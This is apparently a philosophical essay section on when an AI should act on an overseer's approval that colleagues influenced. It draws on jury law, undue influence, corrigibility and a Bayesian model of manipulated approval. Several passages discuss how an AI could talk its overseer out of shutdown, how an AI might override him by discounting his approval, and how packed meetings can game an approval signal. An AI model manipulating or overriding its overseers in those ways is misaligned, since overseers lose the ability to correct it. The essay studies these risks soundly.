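If Juror 32 had said yes in the first poll and told a lawyer a week later that the others had forced him, the court would almost certainly have refused to consider his claim. When someone challenges a verdict, *Rule 606. Juror’s Competency as a Witness* of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars jurors from testifying about what anyone said or did during deliberations, how anything affected a vote, or what any juror was thinking. The rule makes exceptions for outside information, outside influence and mistakes in filling in the verdict form.

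Congress enacted the Senate's version of this rule in 1975. The House of Representatives had wanted to bar only evidence about jurors' thoughts, which would have let jurors report misconduct in the jury room. The Senate objected that losing parties would harass jurors for such evidence, and that people don't speak frankly if they expect a court to examine the conversation later.

Courts have applied the rule even when the evidence seems important. According to the textbook chapter *Competency of Jurors*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to admit evidence that jurors had been drunk, because drunkenness was an internal influence. In 2014 the Court applied the rule to a claim that a juror had lied during jury selection. The rule also covers quotient verdicts, in which jurors adopt the average of their individual figures, much as Hugh might reach 56 by splitting the difference. Tennessee courts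 make an exception and let jurors reveal that they agreed in advance to be bound by an average or a game of chance.

The poll makes this restriction less severe, because a judge can question jurors before they leave court, when nobody has had a chance to tamper with them. But a juror too intimidated to speak up in front of the other eleven will not get another chance. The restriction also leaves courts with little evidence of how often their instructions fail. Courts have used these safeguards for a long time, which shows that they are workable but not that jurors' verdicts are usually their own.

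The Supreme Court made one further exception in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado*. After the trial, two jurors reported that a third had argued that the defendant was guilty because he was Mexican. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pena-Rodriguez v. Colorado*, the Court ruled 5–3 in March 2017 that judges must be able to consider evidence that a juror clearly relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict. The juror's statement must tend to show that racial hostility was a significant motive for their vote, which *The False Promise of Peña-Rodriguez* describes as a high bar. SCOTUSblog explains that the Court thought jurors might be especially reluctant to report a colleague's racism, and that leaving it unaddressed would damage confidence in verdicts generally. The Court didn't decide how much evidence of bias requires a new trial.

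Under this exception, judges reject a vote like the third juror's because race is an unacceptable reason for convicting someone, no matter whose reason it is. Nobody pressed him into his view, and he may have held it wholeheartedly and been ready to defend it. A verdict can therefore be entirely a person's own and still lack legitimacy. If Hugh gave a rating out of contempt for old people, it could pass most tests of autonomy, and the hospital would still have good grounds to reject it.

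### Who belongs in the discussion?

Rule 606(b) treats the same influence differently depending on its source. A juror can testify that a bailiff commented on the case, that someone brought in a newspaper report or that a stranger threatened a juror's family, but not that another juror shouted for three hours until everyone gave in. *Becoming Penelopes* argues that the rule has produced unclear distinctions and inconsistent judgments. The drafting committee also doubted that the jury-room door was always the right dividing point.

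The distinction makes more sense if it depends on who is properly part of the deliberation. The law allows jurors to put a good deal of pressure on one another but allows very little from outsiders. Jurors have gone through the same selection process, sworn the same oath and heard the same evidence, and each has one vote and shares responsibility for the verdict. A bailiff has none of these ties to the decision, and neither the prosecution nor the defence has had a chance to challenge a newspaper report.

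If a juror brought in survival figures that nobody had presented at trial, they would be outside information and might overturn the verdict, even if accurate. If Hugh were a juror who gave way to a senior colleague, the court would probably never hear about it. The data history is therefore the one most likely to cause trouble in a courtroom, although it looks best by nearly every philosophical test. A jury's job is to decide on evidence that both sides have had a chance to contest, while an overseer's job includes finding out what he doesn't know. A better lesson from juries is that someone should check new information before it influences the verdict, and that participants with something to gain shouldn't be able to present themselves as equals.

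A list of approved participants isn't enough, because it restricts who speaks but not what they say. In the career history, Hugh's colleague belongs in the meeting, but her remark about the promotions panel introduces an inducement unrelated to the question.

### When trust calls for an explanation

English law on undue influence looks at pressure between people who know each other well. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls said that the court examines how a person's intention to enter a transaction was produced. If someone else produced it by unacceptable means, the court won't let the transaction stand, even though the person intended it.

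Direct evidence of what happened in private is usually scarce, so a court can infer undue influence if a person placed trust and confidence in the other party to manage their affairs, and the transaction calls for an explanation because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it. The inference stands unless the other party produces evidence against it. In some relationships, the law assumes that one party has influence over the other, as a doctor has over a patient, but that doesn't make every gift from a patient to a doctor suspect. Marriage isn't one of these relationships, and Lord Nicholls thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts wouldn't ordinarily call for an explanation, since she often shares in the fortunes of the business.

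This helps with the case of the senior doctor, on which the theories of autonomy disagreed. Hugh's twenty years of trust in her wouldn't be suspicious alone, and neither would a rule that helps patients and does nothing for her. But if her next grant depended on the rule, Hugh's sudden change of mind would need explaining, and she would have to show that he had exercised his own judgment. No one would have to prove that she had manipulated him.

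Independent advice is the usual safeguard, and *Etridge* set out what it should involve. A bank that knows a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts should make sure a solicitor meets her face to face without him. The solicitor explains the documents and the risk in plain language, tells her she has a choice, and asks whether she wants to go ahead. The decision remains hers, so the solicitor shouldn't veto a bargain for being unwise, but should refuse to act if she is obviously being grievously wronged.

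Lord Nicholls recognised that independent advice doesn't always work. A person can understand exactly what they are signing and still be under someone else's influence. Advice is better at correcting ignorance than at overcoming fear or habitual obedience, so an hour with an independent expert might do nothing for Hugh if he has adopted the senior doctor's views for twenty years. The procedure also mainly protects the bank. A bank that follows it can ordinarily enforce the guarantee even if the husband did pressure his wife, so she may bear the loss from a decision that was not her own.

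### The one who decides must hear

A different worry with government officials is that the person who signs a decision may not have made it. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards challenged an order by the Secretary of Agriculture capping their fees. They alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence, and had learned about the case only by consulting his subordinates. The Supreme Court said that, if so, the order was invalid: "The one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the evidence and subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary had to consider it himself before deciding.

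This usefully distinguishes help from substitution. Hugh can have an assistant summarise 500 pages of survival data, but he can't just sign the assistant's rating. In the senior history, choosing a trustworthy adviser might satisfy Goodin, but *Morgan* would also require Hugh to weigh the case for the rule himself.

The Court then declined to check closely whether the Secretary had done his duty. When the case returned in 1938, it struck down the order because the agents hadn't had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's claims, but it said courts shouldn't probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required. In later litigation, lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In 1941 the Court said he should never have been questioned this way, because an official deserves the same protection as a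 judge.

Requiring an official to think about the evidence is in some tension with refusing to ask whether he did, because an official who had skimmed the file would be hard to catch. The Court eased this tension in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), which allows such questioning if there is a strong showing of bad faith or if the official left no findings that explain the decision. That gives officials a good reason to write down their reasoning when they decide.

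### Help that leaves the decision with the person

All these rules mainly guard against other people's influence. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) addresses the opposite concern, that a person may need other people to decide at all. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. A supporter might explain a tenancy agreement in simpler words, or help a man who doesn't speak to tell his bank what he wants. States must also provide safeguards so that support respects the person's "rights, will and preferences" and is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence.

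In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this strictly, saying that states should replace guardians who decide for a person with supporters who help the person decide. People should be able to refuse support or end it, and others should be able to challenge a supporter who ignores what the person wants. If significant efforts fail to determine a person's wishes, the decision should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences, not someone else's view of their best interests. Some states disagree, including Australia and Canada, which declared when they ratified the convention that they understand it to permit substitute decision-making in some circumstances.

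Like Christman's therapist, a supporter helps someone reach their own decision, but the convention also gives the supporter duties that others can enforce. Those duties may not stop a supporter from steering someone into a care home just by always mentioning the risks of living alone before its pleasures.

### A shared pattern, and its limits for an AI's overseer

The four areas of law use similar methods for different purposes.

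| | Who takes part | What the law rules out | How the person affirms the decision | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juries | Jurors whom the court has screened | Outside contact, and a judge's pressure to agree | Each answers separately if polled | Outside influence, but very little of the discussion |
| Guarantees | An independent solicitor, without the husband present | Abuse of trust | The wife tells the solicitor whether to go ahead | The relationship and the transaction |
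| Officials | Subordinates may sift the evidence | Deciding without considering the evidence | The official issues the order | The record and the stated reasons |
| Supported decisions | Supporters whom the person can refuse | Conflicts of interest and undue influence | The person expresses their own will | The supporter's conduct |

In each case, the law controls who takes part, forbids certain pressures and requires the person to affirm the decision individually. It mostly avoids investigating the person's thoughts. Even claims of undue influence, which concern how an intention was produced, usually rest on outward facts. Someone who doubted Hugh's 56 could likewise ask who was in the meeting, what they stood to gain and whether he could have said no.

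Some of the reasons for not asking how a juror reached a verdict don't apply to an overseer. Courts protect jurors partly because a losing party has a strong incentive to harass them, and because trials have to end. There may be no one trying to overturn Hugh's verdict, and he may be willing to explain it. Hugh also has to give more verdicts, and an AI that predicts his ratings needs his reasons for the last one, whereas a court has little need to predict how the same jurors would decide another case. The argument about frankness still applies, since Hugh's colleagues may say less if they know that an AI will study the conversation.

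A court can also replace jurors, but an approval-directed AI can't replace its overseer. If a jury can't agree or a juror was coerced, the court can usually assemble twelve others, whose verdict will do just as well. Jury law protects each juror's independence without requiring particular people to serve. An AI built to follow Hugh can only go back to Hugh, who has already heard his colleagues' views and knows what they want him to say.

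Polling, the solicitor's meeting and supported decision-making all depend on the person giving an answer, and the UN committee accepts an interpretation of someone's will only when nobody can find out what they want. Arthur, the AI in Christiano's proposal, reverses this order by normally acting on a prediction of the overseer's approval. When it does, the overseer has no chance to hesitate the way Juror 32 did when the judge asked whether the verdict was his.

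All these rules must be applied by someone who isn't trying to influence the decision. A judge polls the jury but doesn't vote, and a solicitor can explain a guarantee while having no stake in whether the wife signs it. If an AI proposes the bed rule, discusses it with Hugh and then decides whether his approval was free, it is adviser, interested party and judge at once.

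## Why should an AI defer to this verdict, and do those reasons survive group deliberation?

How much it matters that Hugh's colleagues influenced his 56 depends on why the AI should act on it. There are at least five possible reasons. Hugh's approval might be good evidence. Acting on it might respect his autonomy. His position might give him authority over the AI. The hospital might need a particular person to answer for what the AI does. Or people might need to keep the power to correct the AI, whatever their views and however they formed them. Other people's influence on Hugh weakens some of these reasons, does not affect others and occasionally strengthens one.

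### Approval as evidence

An AI that doesn't know whether the bed rule is good can treat Hugh's approval as a sign that it is and, separately, as a sign of what Hugh values.

Hugh's verdict usually becomes better evidence of what is good when he listens to people who know more than he does. In a draft circulated with *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2023), Enoch imagines that you think a formula is a theorem and a colleague, whom you know to be a much better mathematician, says it isn't. Sticking to your own opinion for the sake of thinking for yourself would be irrational, like judging a liquid's temperature with your finger when you have a thermometer. Enoch admits that political questions seem harder, and questions of fairness may be too. But if the point holds even roughly, Hugh's 56 in the senior history is better evidence about the rule than his 30 was.

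It is worse evidence of what Hugh values, because he would have given the same answer if he had cared twice as much about old patients, so long as he still trusted the senior doctor. In the career history, his rating is no evidence of either kind, and an AI could learn from it at most that he wants to be promoted.

An approval-directed AI also needs some reason to follow Hugh in particular, and treating his verdict as evidence of what is good doesn't provide one. If the AI only needed to know whether the rule was good, it could ask the senior doctor directly, or ask fifty doctors, and it could set aside their answers if it had better evidence of its own.

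### The last word and one's own commitments

Respect for his autonomy would be such a reason. Enoch divides autonomy into two values, sovereignty and non-alienation. A person has sovereignty over a matter if they have the last word on it, and non-alienation if what happens fits their deep commitments. Someone who cares about their diet but gives in and decides to eat dessert has sovereignty without non-alienation. If their son takes the dessert away, he brings their life closer to their commitments but deprives them of the last word.

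The career history case resembles the dessert case. The AI waited for Hugh's answer and did what he said, so Hugh had the final say, but he used it to approve a rule that he thinks wrongs old patients. (If his colleague had threatened him, he would have lost some of his sovereignty too.) An AI that checked only whether Hugh had the final say would find nothing wrong.

Arthur, the AI in Christiano's proposal, risks the opposite loss, because it normally acts on a prediction of what Hugh would say. If the prediction is right, the result may fit Hugh's commitments perfectly, but he never had the last word. Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) makes the same point about a policy that fits a person's principles but that the state enforces without their actual consent. Predicted approval can still have value. Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017)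 uses the distinction between having the last word and getting a result that fits one's commitments to defend the view that what someone would agree to can matter morally even if they never agreed to it.

Having both values is still not enough for full autonomy. Enoch describes a man who keeps kosher but finds bacon hard to resist. His cafeteria's owner knows this and puts the bacon where he is less likely to notice it. The man could still take it, and by not taking it he does what he most deeply wants. But he left it alone partly because of what the owner did. For Enoch, a fully autonomous choice fits the person's commitments *because* the person had the last word, just as an archer's shot should hit the target because of the archer's skill and not a lucky gust.

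Suppose Hugh is committed to following good evidence but gets stubborn when he is tired, so a colleague arranges to show him the survival figures at nine in the morning. Enoch would find some loss of autonomy in that choice of timing, though probably a small one, since he thinks autonomy comes in degrees and few of our choices are fully autonomous. Giving Hugh the figures involves no such loss, because the information feeds into his reasoning instead of bypassing it.

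The senior history is harder to classify. Even if the rule happens to fit Hugh's commitments, he approved it because of the doctor's judgment rather than his own. But Enoch also thinks that relying on others can be an exercise of autonomy. People can sensibly let an expert arrange their pension, because all they want is a good pension. When you choose a romantic partner, though, it matters that you make the choice yourself, even if your mother would make a better one.

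The bed rule may not belong with either example, because it is hardly about Hugh's life. Enoch describes the value of shaping one's own life, and this rule determines which strangers get a bed. Respect for Hugh's autonomy would be a strong reason to follow him if the AI managed his savings, but here it is a fairly weak one. It mostly protects his interest in not having an AI act in his name in ways he rejects.

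### What would give Hugh authority?

The hospital appointed Hugh, and the AI does what he says. That may be only de facto authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from authority in the normative sense in its discussion of the state. People obey a de facto authority largely because they think, perhaps wrongly, that it has a right to rule.

The most influential account of when authority is legitimate comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, describes the problem as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate if it helps its subjects do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

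- **Normal justification.** The subject would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to it if it tried to follow the authority than if it didn't.
- **Independence.** The matter is one on which acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself.
- **Dependence.** The authority's directives come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the subject.

A directive that meets these conditions gives the subject a reason to act and also an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on considerations against the directive. If Hugh had authority of this kind, the AI would stop acting on its doubts about the bed rule instead of weighing them against his 56.

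It is a little odd to ask which reasons apply to an AI, but suppose that this one ought to do what is best for the patients. Independence is then easy to satisfy, unless it is valuable for an AI to decide things for itself. Normal justification is harder to satisfy. Suppose again that Hugh misjudges 30 per cent of rules like this one and the senior doctor misjudges 10 per cent, and that the AI on its own would misjudge 20 per cent. The AI would do worse by following the verdicts Hugh reaches alone than by ignoring them, so Hugh has no authority over it when he judges alone. If he adopts the senior doctor's verdicts after their discussion, the AI's error rate falls to 10 per cent when it follows him, so the discussion has given him authority he didn't have before.

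However, he now seems to fail the dependence condition, because his directive no longer comes from his own attempt to weigh the reasons. In the data and fairness histories, he can meet both conditions if what he learns makes him more accurate than the AI. In the career history, he fails the dependence condition outright, because his promotion isn't a reason that applies to the AI.

On Raz's account, if the AI's error rate fell to 5 per cent, neither Hugh nor the senior doctor would have authority over it. An AI that overestimated its own accuracy would reach the same conclusion, just when people would most want it to defer. Raz also came to hold that subjects must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, though Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work conflict with this. An AI that sees only a 30 followed by a 56 can't know whether the person behind the second number meets Raz's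 conditions.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers reasons of the wrong kind. A brilliant cardiologist visiting her aunt on the ward doesn't acquire a right to give the nurses orders, even if the patients would do better if the nurses obeyed her. She lacks a position at the hospital, and Hugh has one. Raz himself gives consent only a small part in justifying authority, since he thinks it can decide marginal cases.

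If Hugh's authority comes from his appointment, his colleagues' influence matters much less. Hospitals expect their staff to consult one another, so his approval still stands in the data and fairness histories, and probably in the senior history too unless the hospital wanted his independent opinion. Trading a rating for a promotion abuses the post, but the hospital might still treat his approval as valid until somebody found out about the trade.

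### Someone to answer for it

If the bed rule goes badly, a patient's family will want to know who decided on it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that we often expect human subordinates to question or override illegal and unethical orders, and to take ultimate responsibility for their actions. It suggests that AI systems may not yet be able to do this. If they can't, a human has to take responsibility, and an AI that waits for Hugh's yes makes it clear to everyone that he is the one responsible.

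Group discussion makes this more useful, because when four doctors decide something together, each can point to the other three. Hugh may say that his colleagues talked him into the rule, but he is still the one who approved it. This is equally true in the career history, where he has more to answer for because he let through a rule he thought was unfair. If he had approved it under a serious threat, much of the blame would pass to whoever made the threat, because it is unfair to hold someone fully responsible for a decision they couldn't refuse.

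Accountability is an incomplete reason for acting on a verdict, though. It explains why the AI shouldn't adopt the rule without Hugh's approval, but it isn't evidence that the rule is good or even that Hugh wants it. A hospital that cared only about having someone to blame could employ a man to sign whatever his colleagues gave him. Requiring approval does some good if the person who signs expects to have to explain his decision and so thinks harder about it. In the senior history, Hugh could explain only why he trusted the doctor.

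### Whoever says stop

An AI is corrigible if it lets authorised people correct it, change it or shut it down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls corrigibility a foundational safety property that is hard to guarantee, because a capable system may have reasons to protect its current goals. People can fix subtly wrong goals only if the AI doesn't resist.

Where the overseer's opinion came from hardly matters here. If the AI has begun applying the bed rule and Hugh tells it to stop, it should stop, even if he says so because a colleague bullied him or because he had a bad dream about it. If the AI obeyed only corrections that were authentically the overseer's own, it would have an excuse to ignore nearly all of them, since most people who want to correct an AI will have talked to somebody first.

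The argument is much weaker for an instruction to go ahead. Hugh's 56 gives the AI permission to do something new, and if the AI pauses to ask him about it, he can still correct it as easily as before. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an agent that pauses in this way. When the person in charge tells it to kick a puppy, it asks why instead of complying, and it checks whether a nail can go back in if that person later wants it there. In the paper's account, the person in charge also loses power when someone they care about is permanently injured, because nobody can reverse the injury. A patient's death for lack of a bed is the same kind of loss, so an AI that cared about correction would want to be surer of Hugh's 56 than of a later instruction to stop.

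Influence from the AI itself does matter. If the AI talks Hugh out of switching it off, his decision to let it carry on is no longer a check on the AI.

A harder case is an overseer whom somebody else controls completely. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) lists rules under which an AI must not undermine the ability of "legitimate principals" to correct or shut down AI systems, "as allowed given their role". (A principal is someone on whose behalf an AI acts.) *Trustworthy Agentic AI* contrasts a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, with a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. It describes as unsolved the problem of building an AI that accepts legitimate correction but refuses misuse. The AI could judge legitimacy by checking only that Hugh still holds his post and that the post allows him to give this instruction, without assessing his state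 of mind. A controlled overseer would then keep his power until the hospital replaced him. That is a real drawback, but an AI that decided for itself when its overseer's mind was his own would be more dangerous.

### Where the reasons come apart

The table shows how each reason for acting on Hugh's 56 fares in the four histories.

| Reason to act on the 56 | Data | Fairness | Senior | Career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
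| It is evidence that the rule is good | Stronger than before | Stronger, if the argument is sound | Stronger, if she is reliable | None |
| It is evidence of what Hugh values | Stronger than before | Shows what he values now | Weak | None |
| He had the last word | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the remark was a threat |
| It fits his commitments | Yes | Yes | Only if her values match his | No |
| He has authority on Raz's test | If he is now more accurate than the AI | If he is now more accurate than the AI | He may be accurate, but hasn't weighed the reasons | No |
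| He has authority from his post | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the hospital wanted his independent view | He has abused it |
| He can answer for it | Yes | Yes | Only for trusting her | Yes, and he has more to answer for |
| People must be able to correct the AI | Doesn't require acting | Doesn't require acting | Doesn't require acting | Doesn't require acting |

In the senior history, a designer who wanted good bed rules would be pleased that Hugh had listened to the doctor, but one who wanted an AI that expressed Hugh's values would be worried. In the career history, the 56 is useless as evidence and conflicts with Hugh's commitments, but there is still someone to hold responsible for it. "The AI should do what its overseer approves of" is therefore an incomplete specification, because two designers could both accept it and still disagree on half of Hugh's verdicts if they wanted his approval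 for different reasons.

### Are the colleagues smuggling in their values?

Much of the unease about Hugh's meeting comes from an argument like this one:

1. The AI owes deference to Hugh and to nobody else.
2. Hugh's 56 reflects his colleagues' values.
3. An AI that defers to a verdict defers to the people whose values it reflects.
4. So the AI is deferring to people who have no claim to its deference.

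People usually leave the third step unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Arthur, by design, owes deference to Hugh alone. This is less true of the AI systems that companies sell. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that an agent usually serves several principals whose interests may conflict, among them its developer, the organisation that deploys it and its end users. For example, *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI models to behave, ranks Anthropic first, then the businesses that build on the model, then the users, according to Rozenshtein's *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026). In a hospital that used such a system, Hugh would be one principal among several, and his colleagues might also have claims to its deference.

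*Governing AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to the one-overseer picture, because it would place AI agents under a fiduciary duty of loyalty to their principal, like a trustee's. But an agent who is loyal to one person can also have duties to others. A lawyer takes instructions only from her client but may not lie to the court. Likewise, the AI could rely only on Hugh's approval and still owe the patients consideration.

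Whether Hugh's 56 reflects his colleagues' values depends on the history. In the data history it doesn't, because he applied his own values to new figures. In the career history it reflects his own ambition, even though his colleague gets the rule she wanted. The claim that it reflects his colleagues' values is most accurate in the senior history, where his colleague's view of what the old and the young deserve may have directly shaped his rating.

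The third step is the weakest. Suppose a woman's daughter persuades her to leave her savings to a donkey sanctuary. The executor who pays the sanctuary is carrying out the mother's wishes, and he will pay it even if the daughter later changes her mind. In the fairness history, the colleague who persuaded Hugh is in the daughter's position, because she can't change what the AI does by changing her own mind. The senior doctor can change what it does that way for as long as Hugh keeps adopting her opinions. So the argument succeeds against an overseer who passes on someone else's view, but not against one who has come to share it.

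A common reply is that everyone's values have social origins, and Hugh's would even if he deliberated alone. Enoch agrees that none of our preferences are fully self-created, but says that some are still autonomous. A critic could distinguish between influences before and after Hugh's appointment. The hospital knew roughly how his parents, teachers and patients had shaped him when it chose him, but it didn't choose how three colleagues would change him in an afternoon. That is a fair worry about a sudden conversion, but the hospital appointed a person who would keep talking to people. If it had wanted values that never changed, it could have written them down instead of appointing an overseer.

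Some social origins of a preference are also worse than others. Enoch discusses a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and wholeheartedly endorses this. He thinks her preference falls short of autonomy because an injustice against her helped shape it. He offers this as one way a preference can fall short, not as a complete theory.

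Enoch's condition leads to a new answer about the Hugh who has deferred contentedly to the senior doctor for twenty years. If he learned to defer because the hospital unjustly punished junior doctors who disagreed with their seniors, his deference is less than fully his own, however happy he is with it. If he simply came to admire her, the condition gives no reason to doubt that his deference is his own. An AI would have to know a lot about the hospital to tell which case it was dealing with.

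Another reply is that Hugh chose to consult his colleagues. Raz says that people who follow an authority or take advice keep their "ultimate self-reliance", because they use their own judgment to decide whom to follow. That is persuasive for the discussion Hugh agreed to have, but he didn't agree to hear what the promotions panel thought. He also can't hand over every decision. He may let a friend choose his holiday, because the holiday is his, but the hospital gave him the job of judging bed rules, and he can't give that job to the senior doctor just because he thinks highly of her.

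The boldest reply is that the others do have a claim, because people who must live under a rule arguably ought to have some influence on it, whether or not they improve it. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's normal justification test doesn't capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. Lovett and Zuehl imagine a reliable deity who creates an algorithm that produces perfectly just laws. They say that replacing the legislature with it might be worthwhile in a society as unjust as ours, but that something of value would be lost. Similarly, if Hugh could rate bed rules perfectly without speaking to anyone, patients might still object that nobody had asked them.

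This is a good argument for including patients in the meeting, but Hugh met only with three colleagues, all doctors. The doctors have some claim to be heard because they will have to apply the rule, but the old patients who may lose their beds have a much stronger one. A claim to be heard also doesn't entitle anyone to use whatever means works, so it doesn't excuse the remark about the promotions panel. And if patients did influence Hugh, the rule would be more legitimate, but his verdict would be no more his own. The hospital would have a reason to want an overseer who listens to patients, but the AI's reason for acting would still be that Hugh said yes.

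### Can a verdict be Hugh's and everyone's at once?

Two people can hold the same judgment without either of them owning less of it. Once Hugh accepts his colleague's argument about fairness, the judgment is his as well as hers. The smuggled-values argument assumes instead that a value belongs either to Hugh or to his colleagues. The averaging models encourage this assumption because their shares of influence add up to 100 per cent, so a larger share for the colleagues means a smaller one for Hugh.

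Decisions are different, because two people can't each have complete control over the same one. Lovett and Zuehl accept this about democracies, where one citizen's sole authorship of a policy would clash with everyone else's. They argue that people can instead be joint authors of what they do together, provided that it expresses a joint intention. On the account they favour, a group has such an intention when

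- each member aims at the group's doing the thing,
- each has a plan for contributing, and the plans fit together, and
- most of them are disposed to do their part just in case they think that enough of the others will do theirs.

Two people who share a house might decide to paint it blue. One paints the front and back and the other paints the sides, and neither would bother if the other dropped out. The colour then expresses an intention they share, although neither controlled the whole job.

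Lovett and Zuehl add that the aims must be authentic, so someone manipulated into a conviction is in a poor position to be an author of the result. The members also need decent alternatives. The forced labourers who built the pyramids weren't joint authors of them, because anyone who tried to organise the others to do something else would have been executed.

By this standard, all four doctors could be joint authors of the bed rule in the fairness history. Each wants the hospital to adopt it, Hugh's part is to approve it, and the others' part is to apply it on their wards. In the career history, Hugh isn't an author of the rule in this sense, because he aims at his promotion and the rule is a by-product.

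The AI needs Hugh's approval, which only he can give or withhold. It doesn't need the rule to have a single author. A marriage is a joint project, yet each partner has to say "I do" for themselves. In the same way, the approval can be entirely Hugh's even though the rule belongs to all four of them. This seems the best answer to the worry that a verdict must become less Hugh's own as the others share in it.

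This answer doesn't apply to every meeting. If Hugh has compromised, his approval itself depends on the others, like the painter who would put down her brush if her housemate did, and the AI would need to know this. He may also have jointly authored less of the verdict than it appears. Lovett and Zuehl say that people on the losing side of a vote can still help to author the general character of a policy, such as the existence of a public health service, without authoring its exact budget. If Hugh lost the argument about fairness, he might share the aim of having one rule for the whole hospital but have had no part in choosing this one.

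An AI also can't make Hugh an author of the rule by working out that he would have joined in the decision. Lovett and Zuehl consider legislatures whose members are ordinary citizens chosen by lottery. They argue that even if all the other citizens would have voted the same way after the same discussions, this wouldn't make them authors of the laws, because authorship requires an actual causal connection between what people want and what happens. If Arthur predicted that Hugh would have accepted the rule in a meeting that never took place, it might be right, but neither Hugh nor his colleagues would have decided anything.

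## What should an AI do with approval that others helped to form?

If the hospital's AI knows something about the meeting that led to Hugh's 56, it can consider how well the 56 indicates what Hugh would think under better conditions, rather than just obeying or refusing. Christiano sketched a simple model of this in his exchange with Dai about manipulation.

### Learning from a verdict that someone tried to influence

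Let X be the judgment Hugh would reach through some ideal process of deliberation, and X′ the judgment he actually reaches among other people. The AI sees X′, forms its best estimate of X, and acts on that estimate, X″. Someone who wants the bed rule sends Hugh a message M to raise X′, hoping to raise X″ too.

Christiano argues that this can't work predictably if the AI knows everything the sender knows. Call that shared information I. Before Hugh answers, the AI's estimate of X is E[X | I]. Seeing M doesn't change the estimate, because the sender had only I to go on when choosing it. Once Hugh answers, the estimate becomes

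X″ = E[X | I, M, X′]

and its average over all the answers Hugh might give is

E[X″ | I, M] = E[X | I]

whichever message the sender picks. If the AI expected its estimate to end up higher, it should have raised it already.

The adviser described earlier always picks the most favourable of five remarks, which moves Hugh from 30 to 54. An AI that knows this method expects a result of about 54 and learns little from seeing one. If Hugh stops at 40, the AI learns that he resisted more than most people would, and it should lower its estimate.

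Suppose the AI starts with a probability of 0.4 that ideal Hugh would approve of the bed rule. After an open discussion, the real Hugh says yes with probability 0.9 if ideal Hugh would approve and 0.3 if he wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, a yes raises the AI's estimate to

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67

With a panel that argues only for the rule, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8.

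| | Open discussion | One-sided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes if ideal Hugh would approve | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a yes if he wouldn't | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Overall chance of a yes | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| AI's estimate after a yes | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| AI's estimate after a no | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The one-sided panel gets a yes much more often, but that yes is much weaker evidence of what ideal Hugh thinks. In both columns, the AI's estimate still averages 0.4 over Hugh's possible answers. An AI that acts only when its estimate is above 0.5 would adopt the rule after a yes from the open discussion, but keep the present one after a yes from the panel. In the career history, Hugh would say yes whatever ideal Hugh thought, so his answer would leave the estimate at 0.4.

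All this depends on the AI knowing what kind of meeting took place. If it mistakes the one-sided panel for an open discussion, its estimate will average 0.59, and whoever packed the panel will have pushed that estimate in a direction they could predict. If it thinks the two kinds of meeting are equally likely, a yes brings its estimate to 0.53, which is just enough for it to act.

Christiano lists three other complications. First, nobody has defined the ideal process, so nobody can measure the 0.9 or the 0.3. (The hospital could check which of his verdicts Hugh still holds a year later, but that is only a rough substitute.) Second, other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, and an attacker may know more about those people than the AI does. For example, the attacker may know that three colleagues agreed beforehand to say 80. Third, an AI's deference may be quite different from treating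 a judgment as evidence. The hospital's AI, as described so far, adopts the rule whenever Hugh says 50 or more, so it acts on X′ itself and the argument does not apply to it.

People can also exploit discounting. After the one-sided panel, the AI's estimate stays below 0.5 whatever Hugh says. Someone who opposed the rule could therefore defeat it by filling the meeting with its supporters.

### When the AI discounts too freely

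If an AI may dismiss Hugh's approval as "not really Hugh's", the AI is making the decision in his place. Its starting estimate of 0.4 came from its own opinion of Hugh, not from anything he told it. Had it started at 0.1, his yes after the open discussion would have raised the estimate only to 0.25, and he would have had no way to get the rule adopted.

Developers' published rules tend to discourage this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lets a model push back politely but expects it to respect the user's final decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company doesn't want models to autonomously pursue its goal of benefiting humanity. An AI that overruled Hugh for the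 sake of an ideal Hugh would make a similar mistake on a smaller scale.

One sensible restriction is to let doubts about influence make the AI wait or ask again, but never let them justify an action that Hugh has rejected. If he says no, the AI keeps the present rule even if it is 90 per cent sure that ideal Hugh would say yes. Some danger remains, because keeping the present rule also determines who gets a bed, and an AI that preferred that rule could keep it in place by doubting Hugh's approval every time he said yes to a change.

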